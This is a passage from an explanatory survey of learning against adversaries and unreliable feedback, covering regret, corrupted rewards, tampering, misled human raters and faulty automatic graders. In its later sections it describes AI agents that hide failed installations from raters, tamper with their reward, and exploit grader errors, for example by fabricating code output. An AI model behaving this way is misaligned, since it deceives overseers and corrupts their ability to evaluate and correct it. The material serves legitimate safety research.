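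The learner can do better if the opponent remembers only the learner's last few moves. Arora and colleagues have the learner play in blocks, repeating one action throughout each block and treating the average loss as a single observation. After the first few rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only that action, so it reacts as if the learner had always played it.

Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and the opponent remembers one previous move. If the learner divides the game into blocks of 100 rounds, it gets 10,000 observations. Its ordinary regret over those observations might be about 100, and since each observation stands for 100 rounds, that amounts to 10,000 points over the full game. The first round of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action, can add up to 10,000 more in total. Policy regret therefore grows like T^(2/3), where T is the number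 of rounds, the same rate as in the hard partial monitoring games.

Minimising ordinary regret can also lead learners away from cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players each earn 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Defecting earns more against any given move, so two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting. Two players who use tit-for-tat start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, so they earn 0.6 each per round. Their ordinary regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it doesn't count the retaliation that defecting would have provoked.

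Liu and colleagues propose a form of policy regret that accounts for an opponent's retaliation, and tit-for-tat does well by this measure. However, a learner can't always keep this regret low unless there are limits on how strongly the players' strategies depend on the distant past.

### Exploiting a learner with no regret

An opponent can exploit some low-regret learners even when its payoffs depend only on the current round. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this with a game in which the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell below shows the learner's payoff first and the opponent's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

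| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it announced that it would usually play Bottom, the learner would choose Middle.

Suppose instead that the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. In the first half, the learner plays Left, which reaches a total of 50 points, while Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. In the second half, Left loses its lead after 50 rounds and the learner switches to Right. Middle now gains a point every round, but it takes until the end of the game to recover from −500. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent earns about 900 points.

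The learner finishes with 0 points. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned it 0, so it has no regret. But if it had played Middle in the rounds when it played Right, it would have earned about 450 points in those rounds.

Exponential weights switches more gradually, but the same plan works against it in a long enough game. The plan also works against other common methods that favour the action with the best overall record.

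A learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing one action with another every time it used the first, such as playing Middle whenever it played Right. Hartline explains that a learner can do this by keeping a separate record for each action it takes. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, which soon shows that Middle is better. A general method converts any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

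Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with low swap regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that the opponent's best reply is then essentially to play the same strategy in every round, so it gains almost nothing from deception.

Ordinary low regret is enough to protect the learner in a zero-sum game or when the learner has only two actions. In long games, a low-regret learner would therefore avoid most of the losses that Ahmadi and colleagues found in random zero-sum games. In other games, the learner needs low swap regret, which is also sufficient. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can gain in proportion to the number of rounds.

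The protection can take a very long time to work, because the learner may keep making the choice that suits the opponent if doing so lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.001 a round. The guarantee also covers only one learner at a time. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each try to match the opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent wants them to disagree. If the opponent consistently favoured one number, both would learn to choose it. Instead, the opponent can keep both learners near 50–50, so that they disagree about half the time even though each has low swap regret.

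### When the opponent can see the learner's experiments

Randomising is less useful if the opponent can see the random choices. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players who each adjust quantities such as their demand on two shared resources. After each round, each player sees only its own cost. To find out which way to adjust a quantity, a player nudges it slightly up or down at random. If upward nudges tend to raise the player's cost, it lowers the quantity.

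The opponent receives a noisy signal of the learner's nudge in time to add a multiple, c, of that signal to its own action. The learner's cost then changes partly because the opponent has moved, but the learner attributes the whole change to its own nudge. On average, it estimates the effect of its own action on its cost, J₁, as

∇₁J₁ + c Γᵀ ∇₂J₁

plus an error that shrinks as the nudges get smaller. Here ∇₁J₁ is how fast the learner's cost rises with its own action, ∇₂J₁ is how fast it rises with the opponent's, and Γ describes how closely the signal follows the nudge. The second term is the bias, and smaller nudges don't reduce it.

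Suppose each player adjusts one quantity. The learner's loss rises by 2 for each unit the learner adds and falls by 3 for each unit the opponent adds. If the opponent copies half of each change the learner makes, on average, the learner estimates its own effect as 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5, a quarter of the true value. If the opponent copies the whole change, the estimate is −1, and the learner moves in the wrong direction.

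Tang and colleagues proved that the players still settle down, but around a different point. After k rounds, with nudges of size δ and a suitably decreasing step size, their expected squared distance from this new point is at most

M/(δ²k) + Rδ²

where M and R are constants. The theorem requires the original game to pull the players towards a single equilibrium, and the bias to be too weak to overcome that pull. Learning is about as efficient as it would be without deception, so the learner wouldn't notice anything wrong from its speed.

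The new point differs from the old one if the signal carries information about the part of the nudge that matters. Whether the opponent benefits also depends on how the learner's shift affects the opponent's cost. In a simulation, the opponent saw noisy versions of 75% of the nudges. The learner's demand fell from 0.67 to 0.48 for one resource and from 2 to 1.44 for the other, and the opponent's long-run cost fell by about 1.15. The learner's own cost rose by about 0.8, even though every cost it observed was genuine.

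All the proposed defences break the link between the signal and the nudge in the same round. With a delay of one round, the opponent reacts to an old nudge. After the leak, the learner can also reverse its nudge with probability one half, or draw a new one. In simulations, each defence brought the players back close to the original equilibrium. Reversing or redrawing the nudge wouldn't help if the opponent could see the learner's final action before choosing its own.

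An earlier attack did not require the opponent to take part in the game. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) let an adversary add messages to what a learner observed. The messages did not affect rewards or what happened next, and the same situation always came with the same message. A learner that keeps a separate record for each situation is immune, provided it doesn't start out treating some messages differently from others. But a neural network uses the same connections in many situations, so a message can make what it learns in one situation interfere with what it has learned in another.

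In simple control tasks, some adversaries sent messages that stopped neural networks from learning, while others sent messages that helped them learn faster. One adversary taught a simulated robot arm to respond to its messages during training, then used them to steer the arm to the wrong target. These attacks took a lot of preparation, and for one task the adversary practised on more than eight million learners. Lu and colleagues also proved that a learner guaranteed to find the best behaviour in ordinary environments will find it despite the messages, though perhaps much more slowly.

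### Planning for the worst

A learner that can't predict its opponent can look for rules that limit what the opponent can do. In a theory called infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis might be that a supplier delivers late at most 30% of the time, with no prediction of which deliveries will be late. The learner assumes that an enemy decides everything the hypothesis leaves open. If the learner mostly uses the supplier with the best record and occasionally tries the others, its long-run rate of late deliveries will be no higher than the lowest of the suppliers' limits, however the enemy times the delays.

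This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a learner can satisfy it and still behave foolishly when things go better than the worst case. Suppose a learner loses 10 points on every bad day, and wastes 1 more point a day for as long as good and bad days strictly alternate. An enemy with complete control could make it lose 12 points every two days by alternating good and bad days, or 20 by making every day bad. The enemy would make every day bad, and the learner would stop wasting points almost at once. Its strategy is therefore almost perfect by the worst-case standard, but if good and bad days happen to alternate with no enemy involved, it will waste a point every day for as long as they do.

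Adding the hypothesis that every second day is good would fix the problem in this example. The worst the enemy could then do is make the other days bad, so the wasted points would count as regret. But the learner could fail in the same way on a more complicated pattern, and no practical list of hypotheses covers every pattern.

### Leaving, ignoring and being unpredictable

People who can't work out what an opponent is doing often stop dealing with it. This avoids further losses but also ends honest trade. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 to buyers and half are worth $2,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will pay at most the average, $6,000, so owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car stop selling, and only bad cars remain. Each good car that goes unsold loses a possible gain of $2,000. An inspection that costs less than this could make the sale possible,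 unless the inspector secretly works for the seller.

A less drastic response is to ignore one source of information. Suppose a general asks a spy which of two roads the enemy will take. A loyal spy is right 90% of the time, and a spy who works for the enemy always names the wrong road. If there is a 44% chance that the spy has changed sides, the report is right about half the time, and the general loses almost nothing by ignoring it. If the chance is only 20%, the report is right 72% of the time, and ignoring it throws away useful evidence.

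Playing unpredictably also means missing chances to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. A player who noticed that pattern could win every round by playing paper, but would then be predictable, and the opponent might be playing rock only to set up a switch to scissors when the stakes are higher.

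## What happens when the reward itself is false?

Some learners can't trust the reward they receive. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It found a small lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the highest possible reading.

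### True and observed rewards

Everitt and colleagues start with a Markov decision process and add the possibility of false rewards. Every state s has a true reward, Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, and a corruption function, C_s, which turns this into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The corruption function turns any true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged where the sensor works. The agent sees only the resulting observed rewards, but its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew all the facts from the start.

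Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it observes 0. If both readings are correct, it should stay in the shower. If the sensor gives the opposite of the truth in both places, it should bake. As with the spam filter that never got any feedback, its average losses per step in the two worlds add up to 1 however it divides its time, so it loses at least half a point per step in one of them. The worst possible robot would lose one point per step.

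Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the true reward and the corruption function could be anything, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

To see why, we can pair each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so it misses in one every point it gains in the other. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

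### Why exploring more doesn't help

An agent whose rewards are sometimes hidden can keep looking until it sees them. Looking again doesn't help the robot in the shower, because it can learn about the shower's reward only while standing there, where it always gets the same false reading of 1.

Knowing that corruption is rare may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues considered agents that know that at most a few states are corrupt and that many have high true rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward can still settle in a corrupt state. So can a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. It eventually picks the observed reward that it thinks best indicates a high true reward, but the state where it finds that observed reward may be corrupt. In the worst case, both agents miss nearly all the true reward they could have earned.

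A quantilising agent can limit the damage from false rewards by picking at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold and staying there, rather than seeking the highest observed reward. Suppose at most one of 1,000 states is corrupt and at least 32 are truly worth 0.968 or more. With a threshold of 0.968, the agent has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state and otherwise earns at least 0.968, so it loses at most about 0.06 per step. This protection disappears if good states are as rare as corrupt ones.

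Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where one square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and the goal squares were worth 0.9. A standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.01. Quantilising agents observed about the same average, but their true averages were between 0.67 and 0.77, with wide variation from run to run.

### Asking from somewhere else

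The robot could do better if it could learn about the shower while in the kitchen, for example by asking someone there. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback.

Suppose a robot knows that its reward sensor fails in at most one of two rooms, the kitchen and the hall. It reads 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen and 1 for the hall while in the hall. Both readings may be true. But if the hall's reading is false, both rooms could be worth 0, and if the kitchen's is false, both could be worth 1. Now suppose the robot can get a reading for both rooms from either one. If it reads 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall in both places, it can be sure that these are the true rewards, because any others would mean that the sensor had failed in both rooms.

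In general, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one state it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. If q is 3, the second condition requires at least seven states, so that the correct observations are a majority. When every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can travel between all the states, its average regret per step can fall to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning observes each state's reward only from that state, so it meets the conditions only when no risky state is corrupt.

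This theorem applies better to faulty sensors than to mistaken opinions, because it assumes that an error depends on where the agent is and not on which state it is asking about. If everyone the robot asks is wrong about showers in the same way, a majority vote will confirm the mistake, just as Ben's copied answers seemed to confirm Carl's.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to agents that can interfere with their own feedback. For example, an agent might be able to either work, which its supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which its supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

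In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose the supervisor's true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and carrying out tampering adds 10 points to the rating the agent receives. If the agent tampers half the time, the ratings it receives average 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5 points, so working keeps its one-point advantage.

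The proof follows from a short calculation. Let k be the action that the supervisor rates, δ(k) the honest rating, c the points that tampering adds and π(k) the probability that the agent chooses k. Writing E for an average, the agent's expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

Here ∇ log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Its average is 0 because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the last term vanishes, leaving the update the agent would have made with honest ratings. The calculation can separate c from k only because the agent drew its two actions independently.

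Decoupled approval doesn't require the supervisor to recognise or penalise tampering. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, while agents using decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well. But the proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval whichever action the supervisor is rating, so it doesn't cover an agent that could make the supervisor approve of tampering in particular. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action by its long-term results.

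### When the rater is the one misled

Many language models learn from people who compare two outputs and pick the better one. A program infers from these choices how much each output is worth, and training then favours outputs with high inferred values. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes wrong if people misjudge what they are comparing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it.

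*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an agent did. In the paper's model, a rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever output has the higher expected value under that belief. Training therefore maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

In one example, an agent installs one program and may then try to install a second. The rater sees only a log of messages. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error, which the rater would dislike if they knew. The table assumes that a rater who sees no message about the second program thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried.

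| What happened | True value | Message about the second program | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installed both programs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| The second installation failed openly | −4 | Error | −4 |
| The second installation failed and the agent hid it | −5 | None | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the first program | 1 | None | −2 |

If the second installation works half the time, an honest agent that tries it is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth 3.5. An agent that hides its failures is worth only 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so training favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the best policy and causes raters to overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy. In this example, training rewards honesty only if the rater's suspicion is above 83%.

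A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the first program. If the rater is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which an agent does worse to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

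They proved that these are the only two ways to fail, provided that the rater always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If training selects a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy must have a higher apparent value. Compared with the best policy, its value is overestimated more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimated less, which is called overjustification, or both.

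A rater who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average. If the agent always tried the second installation and hid its failures, such a rater would treat every missing message as a failure, like the employer who assumes silent students have the lowest grades. Real raters judge outputs without knowing the policy that produced them.

### Modelling what the rater believes

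If designers knew what the rater believed had happened, they could apply the approval to that event. In the robot example, approval would count in favour of grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

Lang and colleagues found that this helps but doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had been ready to hide an error. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the program can infer only the average of their values from the rater's choices. That average is 11 if both are worth 11, but also if one is worth 1 and the other 21, so the two values are not identifiable. If the program estimates that success with errors hidden is worth 21, it will train the agent to hide errors, and more feedback of the same kind won't correct it.

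In four small simulations, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the feedback was compatible with more than one set of values. One of the three successes was lucky, since its feedback had the same ambiguity.

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, because specifying a probability for everything an agent might have done would be impractical. For example, a programmer reviewing code may care about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and add up the values of the features she believes are present.

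Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program a rating of 2 because she misses its security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and she might even like them. But if she rates another valid program −3 because she notices a flaw, flaws must be worth −5 to her. A system that knows she missed the flaw in the first program can then lower that program's value from 2 to −3.

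Lang and Forré proved that feedback determines the value of everything the agent might do if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes she has seen. The rater can therefore make mistakes, as long as the system knows about them and she has judged enough other examples.

The hard part is knowing what the person believes. Lang and Forré show that the system's model of her beliefs needn't match them exactly, as long as it is flexible enough to represent both her values and her feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from an AI model's internal representations, but this is so far theoretical. To tell which flaws a person has missed, a system must also be better than that person at finding them.

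### Faulty graders and random errors

When a task has a checkable answer, developers often replace the human rater with an automatic grader. The grader may compare an answer with a key, run a program against tests, or be another language model. Training then maximises the chance that the grader accepts a solution, whether or not it is correct (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026).

Automatic graders often misjudge answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In an audit by Xu and colleagues, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected solutions were correct, most often because the grader couldn't handle their language, formatting or notation.

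If errors are random, their effect depends on a single number,

J = (share of correct solutions accepted) − (share of wrong solutions accepted)

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5 (0.8 minus 0.3), so a correct solution earns on average half a point more than a wrong one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how training changes the probability of a wrong solution. If J is above 0, this probability falls towards zero, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If J is 0, the model drifts in no consistent direction, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. In experiments with a small model on Python problems, training switched from helping to harming at about J = 0, as predicted.

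Their model allows unlimited time, which real training doesn't have. In these experiments, the small model scored between 14.6 and 16.0 at a J of 0.3, compared with 20.8 with an accurate grader. It scored lower when most of the grader's errors were accepting wrong programs.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and for some groups the researchers reversed every test result. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score on new problems was within one point of the 89% it reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The study used only 90 new problems and a few runs at each setting, so the true losses could be somewhat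 larger.

The model could learn from groups with reversed rewards because training compares solutions only within a group. Reversing a group turns each solution's advantage over the others into an equal disadvantage, and vice versa. As with mislabelled messages, reversing a share p of the groups multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2p. If p is 20%, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. Reversing the rewards of individual solutions did more harm. When the researchers reversed 10% of them, the model's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

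Some models tolerate random errors much better than others. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72%, close to the 76% it reached without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model, though some of this may reflect their training settings.

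### Systematic errors

A model can learn to exploit a grader's consistent errors, but not its random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check every answer exactly, so they could add errors to the grader and still measure the models' true accuracy. Both models they trained solved about 20% of the sums at the start.

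| Error added to the grader | Sums right after training, Qwen3-1.7B | Sums right after training, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
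| Accepts any solution naming a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistently rejecting correct answers did little lasting damage here, because the models could find another way to present them. Even when the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. But if a grader rejected every answer to a category of questions, a model would have nothing to learn from in that category.

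Consistently accepting wrong answers was much worse. A grader that accepted rough answers was rewarding almost every solution by about the 50th training step. Bad solutions were then about as likely to be rewarded as good ones (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so progress stalled.

The two words affected accuracy differently because the models picked up different habits along with them. Models that learned to use the polite word still worked through the sum properly, so they kept much of their accuracy. Those that learned to name the programming language also began writing code they couldn't run and making up its output. The grader gave these solutions full reward while accuracy fell almost to zero, so a developer watching only the rewards would have seen steady improvement.

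To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a grader that accepted any solution containing the phrase. When a phrase was common at the start, training collapsed if the phrase tended to appear in bad solutions, and accuracy levelled off too early if it tended to appear in good ones. Rarer phrases that appeared in bad solutions tended to disappear before doing any harm.

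A grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much it will harm the models it trains. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted by allowing only those on one side of the correct answer. The narrower grader made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Similarly, in Kearns and Li's work on malicious errors, a small share of well-placed errors can do more harm than a larger share of random ones.

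The error's consistency also matters. When naming the programming language got a solution accepted only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally.

### Graders in actual use

Egashira and colleagues designed these errors themselves, but *Checking the Checkers* describes similar failures with graders that nobody had altered. In one experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed because the model found worthless responses that a language-model judge accepted. In another, a model trained against a system that scored reasoning steps fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics while its reward rose. Plesner and colleagues' model scored at best 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter language model as grader, 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, and 90.0% with real tests. They ran each model grader only once, and the two differed in both how often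 they erred and the kinds of errors they made, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

Systematic errors in the reward don't always redirect learning. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with mistakes the model tended to make. This lowered the average score across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. The tests inflated its training reward by about eight points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Systematic errors seem to do the most damage when a model can reliably trigger them on any question.

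The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from Qwen models, which sometimes improve even with random rewards. Of the 46 training experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. However, Egashira and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

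Developers can correct mistaken rejections without adding much training time. Xu and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the solutions that a rule-based grader had rejected, which raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take about 6% longer.

Wrongly accepted answers are harder to deal with. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this in one step out of ten was enough to get models past most of the early plateaus, but preventing a collapse required it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers, which both graders accepted.
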